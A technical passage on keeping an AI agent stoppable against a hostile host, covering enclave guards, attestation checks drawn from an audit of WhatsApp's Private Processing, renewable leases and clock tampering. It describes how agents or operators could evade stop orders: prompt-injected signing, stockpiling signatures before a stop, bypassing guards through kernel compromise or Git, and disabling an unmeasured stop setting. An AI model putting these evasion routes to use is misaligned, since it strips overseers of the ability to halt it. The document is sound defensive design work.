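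The same service can control access to an agent's saved memory. When an enclave requests a new data key from KMS, it receives one copy that only the enclave can open and another encrypted under a key in KMS. The enclave can encrypt the memory with the data key, store the second copy beside it, and erase the first. After a restart, the enclave needs KMS to decrypt the stored copy, which gives the authority another chance to refuse.

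KMS requires an enclave only if the key's owner sets that condition. An example policy from AWS permits decryption only for an enclave with a particular image hash. But if the owner creates a key without a policy, AWS supplies a default that gives the owner's account full access, including decryption. The agent might then appear to depend on an attested key, while an engineer with the right permissions in that account, or the agent using the engineer's login, could get the same key from a laptop without an enclave. Anyone who can edit the policy can also remove the condition. None of this protects against AWS itself, which runs the host, signs the evidence and releases the key.

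Red Hat explains that in Confidential Containers, the processor measures the virtual machine's base software and configuration, but not the containers loaded afterwards. Measuring containers of several gigabytes would slow startup, and each would need its own virtual machine image. The project instead encrypts or signs the containers and sends the keys to the measured base software. The quote therefore doesn't cover an agent in one of these containers, just as it didn't in Jin and colleagues' test. Two virtual machines with the same base software and configuration have the same measurements even when they run different agents. To stop one agent and leave the other running, an authority has to encrypt each agent's container with a different key.

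### Why the guard needs its own boundary

Suppose the broker has released the maintenance agent's signing key to a guard that runs in the same confidential virtual machine and operating system as the agent. The agent then gains administrator rights.

The agent can now read the key from the guard's memory. It could instead change the guard's code so that the permission check always succeeds. Or it could create its own key pair, request a quote, and ask the broker for the key as though it were the guard. According to NVIDIA, Trustee supports requests for secrets from the workload itself. The measurements would still match, so the broker would have no evidence that the request came from the wrong program.

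An agent could do any of this without having planned it, because malicious text in a web page or email can redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which more than 75 percent of malicious shell commands ran successfully on agents without runtime isolation. Running a shell command is far less than taking over an operating system, but the result suggests that a stopping authority should not count on ordinary agent software to block such commands.

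The host can create a similar problem from outside. In Confidential Containers, the host manages a workload by sending requests to a management program inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA recommends attaching a security policy that limits which operations the host may request, and having the quote cover it. This policy is separate from the broker's policy for releasing keys, so an authority that checks only the broker's policy could overlook it.

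### Three ways to separate them

**A second enclave.** The guard can run in its own confidential virtual machine, or in a smaller enclave such as SGX. The agent reaches it only through messages, so administrator rights in the agent's machine do not give access to the guard's memory. This is the cleanest separation, and it works across processors from different manufacturers.

Bodea and colleagues measured the overhead of giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology limits a server to roughly 500 of them. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, the slowest 1 percent of requests waited at least 38 seconds for an agent to become available, about 22 times as long as with ordinary containers. Attesting the platform took another 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6, although a system can reuse some of these results.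 A guard would add less overhead than these figures suggest, because one guard can serve many agents and does not have to restart when they do. But every request to the guard must still cross an encrypted network connection.

A guard in a separate machine can refuse to use the key, but it cannot halt the agent's process without the host's help or some way to act inside the agent's virtual machine.

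AMD's SEV-SNP divides a confidential virtual machine into a few virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs). The processor keeps a table of which levels may access each page of memory. Software at the most privileged level, VMPL-0, can set the permissions of the levels below it, and an ordinary operating system running at a lower level cannot override those permissions.

Omega's design puts a small monitor at VMPL-0, the software that manages agents and enforces policies at VMPL-1, and the agents at VMPL-2. The processor measures the monitor. The monitor then measures the management software as it loads and lets startup continue only if the measurements match the expected values. An agent must go through the software at VMPL-1 to call a tool, contact another agent or use the model, and that software can also delete the agent's execution environment. A guard at this level could therefore withhold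 a key and halt the process without the host's help, which a guard in a second enclave cannot do.

Switching to a more privileged level and back takes about 0.01 milliseconds, and Bodea and colleagues estimate that these switches would add 0.005 to 0.03 percent to the time an agent needs for a task. They also found that Omega starts an agent about 181 times faster than a new confidential virtual machine starts. But their prototype did not include the VMPL isolation, so they estimated the overhead from the time one switch takes and the number of calls the agents made. Their tests also do not show how well the barrier would withstand an agent that attacked it.

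The trusted side of Omega also contains a lot of software, including Linux and a Python management program with a general-purpose policy engine. A flaw in any of these might give an agent access to the guard. The software also has to keep agents isolated from one another, because there are too few privilege levels for each to have its own and they all share VMPL-2. A guard written only to stop agents could be much smaller.

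Intel's counterpart is called TD partitioning. A supervisor inside a TDX virtual machine runs nested virtual machines and controls their memory. The guard would be part of the supervisor, and the agent would run in a nested machine with its own operating system. The logic is similar to AMD's, but Omega's timings are for AMD processors and don't measure the overhead on Intel's.

A **separate security module** can generate a key internally and never release it. Examples are hardware security modules, smart cards and Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs, security chips found in most computers). Software sends the module data to sign and receives only the signature. The key is never in the computer's memory, so even an agent with full control of the operating system cannot copy it.

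Sambrook and Sovio connected such devices to agents through a standard interface, so the device can be changed without changing the agents' code. They ran most of their tests on a software imitation and confirmed that the system also worked with a real TPM from Infineon. The software library for that TPM supports only public-key pairs, which suits signatures. The TPM could decrypt a key for the model's weights or the agent's memory, but the computer would then have to hold that key in ordinary memory to use it.

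The device protects the key but does not run the program that decides when to use it. Sambrook and Sovio's program runs on the computer, and they explicitly assume that nobody has compromised the operating system's kernel. An agent that compromised the kernel could bypass the program and send requests directly to the device. They also point out an easier route through Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, which developers often configure to sign through the same kind of device. If the agent can run shell commands on such a computer, an ordinary Git command produces a signature without any of the program's checks. They therefore recommend giving people and agents separate keys, and keeping the direct connection to the device off any computer that the agent can reach.

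This approach requires an additional device and the work of managing it, but the checks are fast. Comparing a document with an approved version took less than a millisecond. Against a hostile agent, the device works best combined with one of the other two approaches, so that the program that decides is as well protected as the key. A device that the host owns also accepts requests from the host, unless it requires a secret that only an attested guard has.

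### Signing the wrong thing

Protecting a signing key from theft does not prevent its misuse. The device or enclave produces the same signature whether the agent's operator wanted the document signed or an attacker used a malicious email to trick the agent into requesting it. Security researchers call an agent tricked in this way a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

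Sambrook and Sovio tested both theft and misuse of a private key by giving three AI models ordinary signing tasks and hiding instructions in the documents the models read. Some instructions told the agent to reveal the key. This succeeded in 8 of 36 attempts when the key was in an ordinary file, but when it was in the keystore there was no file to reveal. Other instructions told the agent to sign the wrong document. With the keystore in place but the additional checks turned off, the agent still got the wrong document signed in 18 of 108 attempts.

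These rates depend heavily on the model. Only 1 of 48 attacks succeeded against a fourth model, which the researchers left out of the totals. The researchers also told the models to follow all instructions. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often today's agents would fail, but it does show that secure storage does not prevent this kind of attack.

Their remedy depends on what the operator knows in advance. If the operator has already approved a particular document, the system stores its hash before the agent starts and refuses to sign anything else. This blocked all 108 attempts. The agent cannot change the stored hash, because only the operator can run the command that sets it. A guard that stops agents must likewise keep the commands that renew permission or raise a limit out of the agent's reach.

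Operators often cannot approve the content beforehand. If someone asks an agent to find and fix a bug, the fix does not exist until the agent has written it. For such cases, Sambrook and Sovio added a second AI model that compares each signing request with the user's original instruction. In tests where the user had named a particular contract, the second model blocked all 60 attempts to substitute a file with an unrelated name, but approved all 60 when the attacker called the file "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". In tests with an open-ended task, it approved all 264 signing requests, and only a rule that sends such requests to a person prevented the attacks. The rule depends on that person paying attention, and the researchers acknowledge that people who receive many requests may start approving them out of habit.

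A signing guard will therefore keep signing for a hijacked agent until the authority tells it to stop. The agent could also prepare for a stop by requesting signatures, while it still has permission, on payments or software releases it plans to use later. Those signatures would remain valid after the guard erased the key. Sambrook and Sovio's system limits the number of signatures per session, to 15 in their tests, which would also limit how many the agent could stockpile. Putting an expiry date inside each signed document would help further, if the receiving service checks it.

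## Checking the quote before trusting the enclave

Before a key broker gives the guard its signing key, a verifier has to decide whether to accept the enclave's quote. This takes about seven checks, and skipping one can release the key to the wrong program. Meta's Private Processing service for WhatsApp is a well-documented example. It runs AI models that summarise messages and suggest wording inside confidential virtual machines built on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that nobody outside a conversation can read the messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". The phone app acts as the verifier and sends messages only after checking the enclave's quote, as a broker should before releasing a key.

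Six consultants from the security company Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Processing service in February 2025, before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of high severity. The attackers the consultants considered included Meta's own engineers, who control the host. An operator who wants to keep an agent running against a stop order has similar access. Meta fully resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four. The consultants had rated the other eight low-severity or informational.

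### The checks in order

The verifier first checks the signature on the quote and follows the certificates up to the hardware maker's root certificate. Without this check, a host could forge a quote and sign it with a key it generated itself. The verifier also checks the maker's lists of revoked certificates. Otherwise, it would still accept quotes signed with a key that the maker knows is stolen.

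Revocation lists help only if the chipmaker keeps them up to date. Hess and colleagues found that signing keys from compromised AMD processors were freely available online, and that AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. The WhatsApp app accepted any genuine AMD chip, so one of these keys would have been enough to impersonate the service. The auditors recommended checking the chip's identity number against a list of machines that Meta controls. The number has to come from AMD's certificate, because someone with a stolen key can write any number into the quote.

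The next check is the firmware version, because old firmware may have known security flaws. With AMD, the version appears in both the quote and the certificate for the key that signed it. The app used to trust the number in the quote, so an attacker who had taken over old firmware could have inserted the latest version number and passed. The certificate would still show the old version, because each firmware version has its own signing key and old firmware cannot derive the key of a newer version. The app now compares the two numbers.

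The verifier then examines the enclave's settings. If debug mode is on, the host can read the guard's memory, including the key. The WhatsApp app rejected debug mode and required a setting that rules out AMD's migration agent, which helps move a running virtual machine to another server. It also checked the privilege level of the software that requested the quote. This check would be important in a design like Omega, where the guard could run at VMPL-1 and the agent at VMPL-2, because without it the agent might present its own quote as the guard's. The app did not check several other settings, including one that bars add-on memory devices that an attacker could use to tamper with the enclave's memory. Meta replied that its kernel did not yet support most of these settings.

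After checking the settings, the verifier compares the measurement with the expected value. Without this comparison, the broker would give the key to any program running in a genuine enclave, including one written to publish the key. A list of approved measurements can also be too loose. The WhatsApp app looked measurements up in a public log but did not check which log they came from, so an engineer could have registered a malicious virtual machine in a test log that nobody monitored. The same mistake let one approved enclave stand in for another that did a different job. A broker that accepts every approved image could similarly give the guard's key to a virtual machine that contains no guard. Log entries also did not expire, so a host could have run an old version with a known flaw. Entries for virtual machines now expire after three weeks.

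The verifier also recalculates REPORTDATA from the nonce it sent and the public key it received. If the quote is not bound to the public key, the host can forward a genuine enclave's quote but replace the enclave's public key with its own. The broker would then encrypt the guard's signing key with the host's public key, and the host could decrypt it.

WhatsApp's quotes were bound to a public key but contained no nonce, a random number used only once. Hess and colleagues describe how engineers could have exploited this. The engineers would buy an ordinary AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp virtual machine on it, and attack its memory until they obtained the private key. They would then put the key and its quote on a server inside Meta's network, which could impersonate the enclave from then on without special hardware. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the quote.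 In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits recommends binding the quote to a value calculated from the record of the connection's opening handshake.

Fresh quotes are quick to produce and check. In tests by Jin and colleagues on a Nitro Enclave, producing one took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5.

If the model runs on GPUs, their attestation reports need checking too. WhatsApp's virtual machines switched on the GPUs' confidential mode but never verified a report from them. A host could have connected a device that imitated a protected GPU, copied the data, and passed the work to a real GPU in unprotected mode. The same attack on an agent would give the host a copy of the model's weights, which it could run without the key. Before starting their main service, the virtual machines now check the GPUs and the switches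 that connect them. When the auditors reviewed this fix, Meta had not yet added revocation checks for the GPUs but planned to.

### What the measurement leaves out

A quote can pass every check even though the host controls what the enclave does. This happens when the enclave uses data that its measurement does not cover.

WhatsApp's virtual machines read some of their configuration from a disk image that the host supplied at start-up. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. The variable LD_PRELOAD tells Linux to load extra code into a program. An engineer could have used it to run a malicious file with full administrator rights without changing the quote. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and limits their values to 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes.

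The host also supplied ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs. Hess and colleagues created one that described a fake device. When the virtual machine started, it wrote a value of their choice into protected memory without changing the measurement. Meta's new bootloader compares the tables with an expected hash, which the measurement covers, so the host can no longer change them without detection.

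Even a hash of the right files can miss something. Meta calculated the hash for a folder of model weights and prompts from the files' contents, in alphabetical order of their names, but left out the names themselves:

folder hash = SHA-256(SHA-256(file 1) ‖ SHA-256(file 2))

An engineer could therefore rename the files, as long as they stayed in the same order, and make the enclave use a file for the wrong purpose. Meta did not fix this, arguing that these folders cannot contain executable code and that its internal controls limit the risk. In a guard, someone could use the same flaw to swap a test agent's limits with the real agent's.

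A program can also make the right comparison and ignore the result. One measured service in WhatsApp's virtual machines checked whether the weights and prompts matched the public log. When the auditors altered a file, the checking service reported an error and failed, but the main service started anyway. The developers had required the check to run first, but not to succeed. Meta fixed this, and the main service no longer starts if the check fails.

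### A stop routine that never runs

Suppose that the guard for the maintenance agent runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine and holds the key that signs code changes. Before each signature it applies this rule:

if stop_check = on, and the authority has ordered a stop, refuse to sign

The developers added the stop_check setting to test the guard without connecting it to the authority. The guard reads the setting from a small disk that the host supplies. The measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and the guard's program, including the stop routine, but not the disk.

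The host sets stop_check to off and starts the virtual machine. The certificates lead back to Intel, the firmware is current, debug mode is off, and the nonce and public key match. The measurement also matches. If R₀ is the register's value before the guard loads, its value afterwards is

R₁ = Hash(R₀ ‖ Hash(guard program))

This calculation does not include the stop_check setting, so R₁ is the same whether the setting is on or off. The broker releases the key. A week later the authority orders a stop, and the order arrives, but the guard keeps signing. The quote was genuine and covered the stop routine, but the routine never took effect.

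Meta's restrictions on environment variables would not prevent this. They block suspicious names and characters, but "off" contains only ordinary letters and is a value the guard is supposed to accept.

The design needs to measure the setting. Start-up code, itself already measured, reads the configuration into protected memory, hashes that copy, and extends the register before the guard starts:

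R₂ = Hash(R₁ ‖ Hash(configuration))

If stop_check is off, R₂ differs from the expected value, and the broker withholds the key. This works only if the broker's policy checks R₂. The guard must also use the copy in protected memory and never reload the setting. If it read the disk again, the host could supply "on" to the start-up code and "off" to the guard.

Removing the setting from the version that receives the real key would be simpler still. The developers can keep it in a test version, which the broker refuses because its measurement is different.

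Other values need the same protection. If the host can replace the public key that the guard uses to recognise the authority, it can approve its own requests. If it can change the maximum length of a permission, it can make permissions last as long as it likes. Trail of Bits writes that negative testing, which deliberately supplies bad inputs, would have caught many of WhatsApp's problems. For this guard, a tester would switch stop_check off and confirm that the broker refuses to release the key, then order a stop and confirm that the next signature fails.

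### Linking the measurement to the source code

People review source code, but the processor measures the compiled program, so someone has to show that the two correspond. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, and can calculate the expected measurement without trusting the developer. This requires fixing the version of every tool and library and removing anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps.

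WhatsApp's virtual machines did not have reproducible builds. An engineer compiled the bootloader by hand, and Meta's systems fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues describe an attack in which a developer replaces the bootloader with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash when checking the next software to load. The altered bootloader behaves normally in tests, so Meta approves it and publishes its measurement. The developer then tries variations of a malicious start-up file until the hash of one begins with the right 4 bytes, which a computer can do quickly because there are only about 4.3 billion possibilities. The measurement still matches the published one, even though the developer controls the virtual machine.

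Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks the source or hash of every component. This makes such a change much harder to hide inside the company, but outsiders still cannot fully reproduce the virtual machines. Gloria Z describes a common substitute, in which a build service such as GitHub Actions compiles the program and signs a statement linking it to its source. The stopping authority then has to trust the build service.

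A public log serves a different purpose. The company publishes the measurement of every version it runs, and the verifier rejects any version that is not in the log. The company can then no longer give one user a secret, altered version. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log for WhatsApp, and signs and timestamps each successive edition. At the time of the audit, the editions were not linked to one another. If Cloudflare and Meta worked together, they could show different histories to different people, who would have to compare every edition to notice. Hess and colleagues suggested including the previous edition's hash in the next one:

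new log hash = SHA-256(old log hash ‖ new entry)

Two people with the same latest hash would then know they had the same history. Meta has not made this change. The auditors rated the issue as informational because they had excluded collusion between the two companies from their review.

The audit's standard for WhatsApp was "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code could run as long as someone was likely to discover it later. That can deter a company that fears for its reputation, but it is a poor standard for stopping an agent, which may finish its work before anyone examines the log. A broker should therefore require a measurement that somebody has already reviewed, and use the log to check afterwards which versions the developer published.

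### What a valid quote leaves open

Even a complete measurement of a reproducible program describes only what the enclave loaded. If the agent exploits a kernel flaw an hour after start-up and changes the guard's code in memory, the measurement registers stay the same. If the broker then sends a new nonce, it gets a new quote with the old measurements, because the nonce shows only that the quote is recent.

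An agent that takes over the virtual machine may also be able to falsify the records of software that loads later. Meta was considering a design in which a program inside the virtual machine would measure each application container and include the results in its quotes. Hess and colleagues warned that a malicious application that broke out of its container could then report false measurements to hide the attack. Gloria Z recommends removing everything the enclave does not need, such as command shells and package managers, so that an attacker has fewer ways to change it after launch. This reduces the risk, but the quote still cannot show that no attack has happened.

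A quote does not show that the code is correct either, since an approved guard's measurement matches even if the guard has a bug. Similarly, a hash of an AI model's weights can show that it is the approved model, but not how it will respond to a malicious email. Such an email changes the model's input without changing any measured file.

A quote also does not show where the machine is. It can identify the chip, and an inventory might record where that chip should be, but somebody has to inspect the building to confirm it is there. After the audit, Meta began recording each machine's identity when it first joined the service and publishing hashes of the chips' certificates. This helps Meta notice if the hardware changes later, but according to Hess and colleagues it does not fully establish where the processors came from. A host can also run a second enclave beside the one that supplied the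 quote, and neither can detect the other.

### Proving that a check ran

Some researchers want evidence about what happens after launch. Proof-of-Guardrail, a system by Jin and colleagues, produces evidence for each response an agent gives. It is designed for cases where a developer claims to run a safety guardrail but skips or secretly changes it.

The enclave first loads and measures a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent and passes the agent's inputs and outputs, and its tool calls where relevant, through the guardrail. When a user wants proof of a response, the wrapper requests a signed document that contains its own measurement and the hash of the exchange. If both match what the user calculates, and the wrapper works as intended, the response passed through the guardrail. The main drawback is that the agent runs more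 slowly in the enclave. A guard could use the same method to attach evidence to each signature, showing that it had checked for a stop order first.

The proof is only as useful as the guardrail. In the researchers' tests, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of the unsafe messages, and 41 percent of the messages it flagged were safe. Because its code is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against it until harmful responses get through. A check for a signed stop order would be much more reliable because it would not have to judge what a text means.

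The researchers acknowledge a more serious problem for stopping an agent. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. They suggest allowing developers to add only text prompts and no executable code. That helps with a simple chatbot, but a maintenance agent has to run code, so it would need a separate boundary. The proof also covers only the responses it accompanies, so the developer could run another copy of the agent without a guardrail for users who never ask for proof.

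### Attesting behaviour

A more ambitious proposal is to attest an agent's actions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for research supercomputers, where an agent might obey malicious instructions hidden in a data file. Each agent gets a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitoring program on each computer records when the agent opens files, transfers data, connects to the network or starts other programs. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system can slow the agent down, remove its access to files, suspend it, or terminate it and revoke its credentials.

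AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. The median delay was about half a second, because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period. With reports every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds. These delays don't include the time needed to terminate the agent. Before detection, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little data but enough to hold a 32-byte cryptographic key.

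AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, although these contained only 42 actions. In a separate simulation, its rules about permitted behaviour caught three of the four attacks, and it needed a list of known malicious text patterns to catch the fourth. Li and colleagues say that the main weakness is the profile itself, since an action that it wrongly permits does not count as a violation. They also acknowledge that AEGIS responds only after the first harmful step.

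AEGIS is unsuitable for a hostile host as it stands, because its threat model assumes that the attacker starts without administrator rights and that the defender controls the monitoring programs, the verifier and the job scheduler. An operator who wanted to protect the agent could change the monitor and sign reports of good behaviour. The authority would first need to put the monitor in an enclave, keep it separate from the agent, and check its quote. Attesting the agent's behaviour therefore still depends on attesting the monitor's code.

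A protected monitor could still be useful alongside a guard, because it can detect when an approved agent starts doing something its operator never intended. But the host can discard reports of violations, just as it can discard a stop order, so the guard should stop signing unless the verifier keeps confirming that it has received acceptable reports.

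## Using permissions that expire unless they are renewed

If a host discards stop orders, demanding acknowledgements or resending the orders does not help, because every message passes through the host's equipment.

With a lease, the guard may use its key only for a limited time, and every extension requires a new signed approval. The authority stops the agent by signing no more approvals, so the host has no stop message to block. The host cannot forge an approval without the authority's private key, and if it discards approvals, the agent stops sooner.

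*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the same principle for AI chips, which would not work without a recent licence. Petrie's reason is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Each licence would allow a set number of operations on the chip, whereas a guard in an enclave would usually limit permission by time and therefore need a trusted clock.

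### The lease, step by step

Leases are common in distributed databases and file systems, where one computer gives another temporary control over shared data. Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021), in *T-LEASE*, adapted them to SGX enclaves whose host may tamper with the clock. For a guard that holds an agent's signing key, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The guard starts without permission. It keeps an expiry time E in protected memory, initially set to zero.
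2. To request permission, the guard generates a random nonce n, notes the reading s on its clock, and sends n to the authority.
3. If the agent may continue, the authority signs an approval containing n, the guard's public key and the lease length L.
4. The guard checks the signature and confirms that n is one of its own nonces. It then sets E to s + L, unless E is already later.
5. Before each use of the signing key, the guard compares its clock with E. Once the clock reaches E, the guard refuses to sign and starts its shutdown routine.

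The nonce prevents the host from reusing an old approval. The guard starts the countdown at s, when it sends its request, so the host can't extend the permission by delaying the reply.

Suppose the guard counted 60 seconds from when an approval arrived. It sends a request every 20 seconds and accepts answers to any of its earlier requests. The host could deliver every third approval, which would be enough to keep the agent running, and save the other two. In one day, the authority would sign 4,320 approvals and the host would save 2,880 of them. If the authority then decided to stop the agent, the host could deliver the saved approvals one at a time and keep it running for another 48 hours.

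Counting the 60 seconds from the guard's request makes the saved approvals useless, because each one expires on time even if it has not arrived. Trach and colleagues use the same rule. In their system, if an approval arrives after its lease has run out, the holder has to ask again.

Licences without a time limit are easier to stockpile. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes licences that have identification numbers and that a chip's owner could save for a period when the regulator stops issuing them. It suggests making chips prove that they have used their old licences before they receive more.

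### How long stopping takes

Suppose the authority decides to stop the agent and its signing service learns of the decision immediately. Any approval the guard has or later receives is for a request made before the decision. The guard's permission therefore ends no later than L seconds after the decision, as measured by the guard's clock.

That clock may run slow. If ρ is the largest fraction by which it can do so, it advances by at least 1 − ρ seconds in each real second, and L seconds on the clock take at most L/(1 − ρ) real seconds. If shutdown then takes at most D seconds, including any wait until the guard next looks at its clock,

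time to stop ≤ L/(1 − ρ) + D

Network delay does not appear in the formula, because a late approval only leaves the guard with less time.

With a 60-second lease, a clock that may run 0.1 percent slow, and one second for shutdown, an agent can keep running for at most 60/0.999 + 1, or about 61 seconds, after the decision to stop it. A network link of 10 gigabits per second can carry about 76 gigabytes in that time. The 229-billion-parameter model that Asad and Grunseid ran on protected GPUs would occupy 229 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so the agent could not send out a complete copy of the model. But it could easily send a password, and no practical lease is short enough to prevent that.

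The authority can also calculate, without hearing from the host, when the guard must have stopped signing. It records when it signed its last approval and waits 61 seconds.

An expired lease blocks only the actions that must go through the guard. Even a guard that can delete the agent's environment, as in Omega's design, needs processor time from the host to do so, and a hostile host could run the agent's code without running the guard. The agent could then keep computing, but its next signature or tool call would have to go through the guard, which would block it because the lease had expired.

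### Surviving an outage

A lease that isn't renewed expires whether a hostile host blocked the renewal or a network cable broke, so the lease's length and the time between renewals determine how long an outage the agent can keep running through.

With a 60-second lease and a renewal every 20 seconds, the guard can survive any outage shorter than about 40 seconds. In the worst case, the outage begins just before a renewal is due, when the previous request is 20 seconds old and the lease has 40 seconds left. The guard has to keep retrying during the outage to renew as soon as the connection returns. Each retry needs its own nonce and start time, since an approval for the first attempt might have only a few seconds left.

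Renewing every five seconds would extend the tolerance to about 55 seconds without changing the time to stop. But for 10,000 guards, the authority's signing service would have to produce 2,000 signatures a second instead of 500.

A 24-hour lease with hourly renewals would survive an outage of almost 23 hours, but with the same clock and shutdown time, stopping the agent could take 24 hours and about 90 seconds. The 10-gigabit link could carry about 108 terabytes in that time, more than 400 copies of the model above.

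Petrie's chip design would use licences that remain valid for days, so that owners have time to restore communication or bring new licences by satellite or on a physical storage device. Licences this long may suit a regulator who wants to make stolen chips useless within a week, but they give little protection against an agent that can empty a bank account in an afternoon.

The harm a false shutdown would cause also matters. A company can usually wait an hour for its maintenance agent to prepare the next software release. An agent that controls a factory's cooling system needs a shutdown routine that hands control to a simpler program or a person, and the routine must work without the expired key.

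If the only signing service breaks down, every agent that depends on it will stop when its lease runs out. Backup services reduce this risk, but a stop decision must reach all of them, and the 61 seconds begin only when the last one stops signing. If several parties must sign every renewal, any of them can stop the agent, deliberately or through an outage.

### Who controls the clock

To enforce a lease, the guard only needs to know how much time has passed since a request, not the date. The obvious way to measure this is with the processor's timestamp counter, a register that increases at a fixed rate. The type of enclave determines whether the host can alter the value the guard reads.

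First-generation SGX enclaves cannot read the processor's timestamp counter directly and must ask the operating system, which the host controls. Newer SGX enclaves can read it themselves, but a hypervisor can shift the value or change its apparent speed, and the operating system can alter it while the enclave is interrupted. Intel once offered a separate trusted time function. According to *SvTPM* (2019), it used a protected clock in the machine's management engine and counted in whole seconds. Intel deprecated the function in 2020, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025).

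T-Lease, built by Trach and colleagues, uses the timestamp counter but stops relying on it after every interruption, because the host can tamper with the counter only while the enclave is not running. When the processor interrupts an enclave, it saves the enclave's registers in a reserved area of memory. T-Lease sets one field in that area to zero and checks it later. If the field has changed, the enclave was interrupted, and the lease holder must request a new lease.

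The host may also have changed the counter's speed, so T-Lease measures how many counter ticks a series of random-number instructions takes. The circuit that produces the random numbers has its own clock, which the host cannot slow down through the processor's power settings. But the measurement normally varies between 7,000 and 10,500 ticks, so a host could hide a moderate change in speed.

Trach and colleagues therefore also tested their protocol in a mathematical model where clocks could run up to 50 percent fast or slow. The protocol remained safe if the party granting the lease counted three times as long as the holder before treating it as expired. The factor is three because, in the worst case, every two real seconds register as one second on the holder's slow clock and three on the granter's fast one.

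A TPM security chip has its own timer, but a signed reading takes 50 to 600 milliseconds, according to Trach and colleagues, and the operating system can delay it. A delayed reading shows only the minimum time that has passed, but enforcing a lease requires knowing the maximum. An attacker who owns the TPM can also set its timer to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow.

The guard could instead get the time over the network, but it would still have to measure the interval between messages. Triad, a system for SGX, has a group of enclaves share the time and consult an outside time server when necessary. Its code was not public, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote their own version and attacked it.

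Each Triad enclave calibrates its clock by asking the time server to reply after a chosen wait, then counting the processor's ticks until the reply arrives. The messages are encrypted, but the host can estimate the wait from their timing. If the host delays only the replies with long waits, the enclave overestimates the number of ticks in a second and its clock runs slow. With waits of zero and one second, for example, delaying the one-second replies by a tenth of a second would make the clock about 9 percent slow, so a 60-second lease would last 66 seconds.

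The opposite attack makes the clock run fast, and the error spreads because Triad's enclaves always adopt the latest time they receive from one another. This is disastrous for a database that depends on accurate timestamps, but a lease would only expire early, and the host could already force a shutdown by cutting the power.

In *TriHaRd*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) describe a newer protocol designed to prevent both attacks. It calibrates over a much longer period, such as 100 seconds, and enclaves can no longer change one another's clocks, only check whether they agree. It requires attackers to control fewer than half of the machines in the group. That is plausible when an intruder has taken over a few servers but not when the hostile party owns the data centre, so an authority would have to place most of the machines with other operators.

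Confidential virtual machines protect the timestamp counter better. Bettinger and colleagues describe how TDX stops software inside the virtual machine from changing the counter and detects whether the hypervisor has shifted it while the machine was paused. If it has, the processor reports an error when the hypervisor tries to resume the machine. AMD's Secure TSC for SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine a counter that increases steadily even if the hypervisor or another virtual machine alters its own counter. The guard has to use the protected counter, because the host can still supply a false time in other ways. On AMD processors, the guard should also refuse to start if Secure TSC is off.

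The table applies the formula to several clock errors, assuming in each case that the clock runs slow and shutdown takes one second.

| Source of the clock error | ρ | 60-second lease | 24-hour lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tolerance for internet time synchronisation | 0.000015 | 61.0 s | 24 h 2 s |
| Largest drift reported for Triad without an attack | 0.00021 | 61.0 s | 24 h 19 s |
| Allowance used in the example above | 0.001 | 61.1 s | 24 h 1 min 27 s |
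| TPM timer set as slow as possible | 0.325 | 89.9 s | 35 h 33 min |
| Worst case in the T-Lease model | 0.5 | 121 s | 48 h |

Ordinary clock drift hardly matters, even over a day, and a clock running at half speed only doubles the lease's actual length. The main danger is a host that can freeze the clock or repeatedly set it back, because ρ then has no useful limit and the lease may never expire.

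### Pausing the guard

A host can pause an enclave at any time. If the guard's counter keeps running during the pause, the guard detects when it resumes that its lease has expired. If the host can set the counter back, the guard may resume a week later and calculate that the lease still has 30 seconds left.

An SGX guard can avoid this by treating every interruption as the end of its lease, as T-Lease does. A newer Intel feature, AEX-Notify, runs the developer's code after each interruption and could trigger the renewal. But operating systems interrupt programs constantly. When Bettinger and colleagues tested Triad, most interruptions were 5.4 minutes apart, but only because the researchers had reserved a processor core for the enclave. In a simulation of Triad's original environment, the gaps ranged from 10 milliseconds to 1.6 seconds. At that rate, a guard would spend much of its time requesting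 new leases.

Even with a perfect clock, the host could interrupt the guard just after a successful lease check and resume it a week later, and the guard would then finish the signature even if the lease had expired. T-Lease prevented this with Intel TSX, a processor feature that cancels a group of memory operations if they are interrupted. Intel has since deprecated TSX as well. A guard without it should check the lease before each signature, which limits the damage to signatures already in progress.

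A host can hold a finished signature and deliver it later, and no clock inside the enclave can prevent this. That is another reason to put an expiry date in each signed document.

### Restarting from an old file

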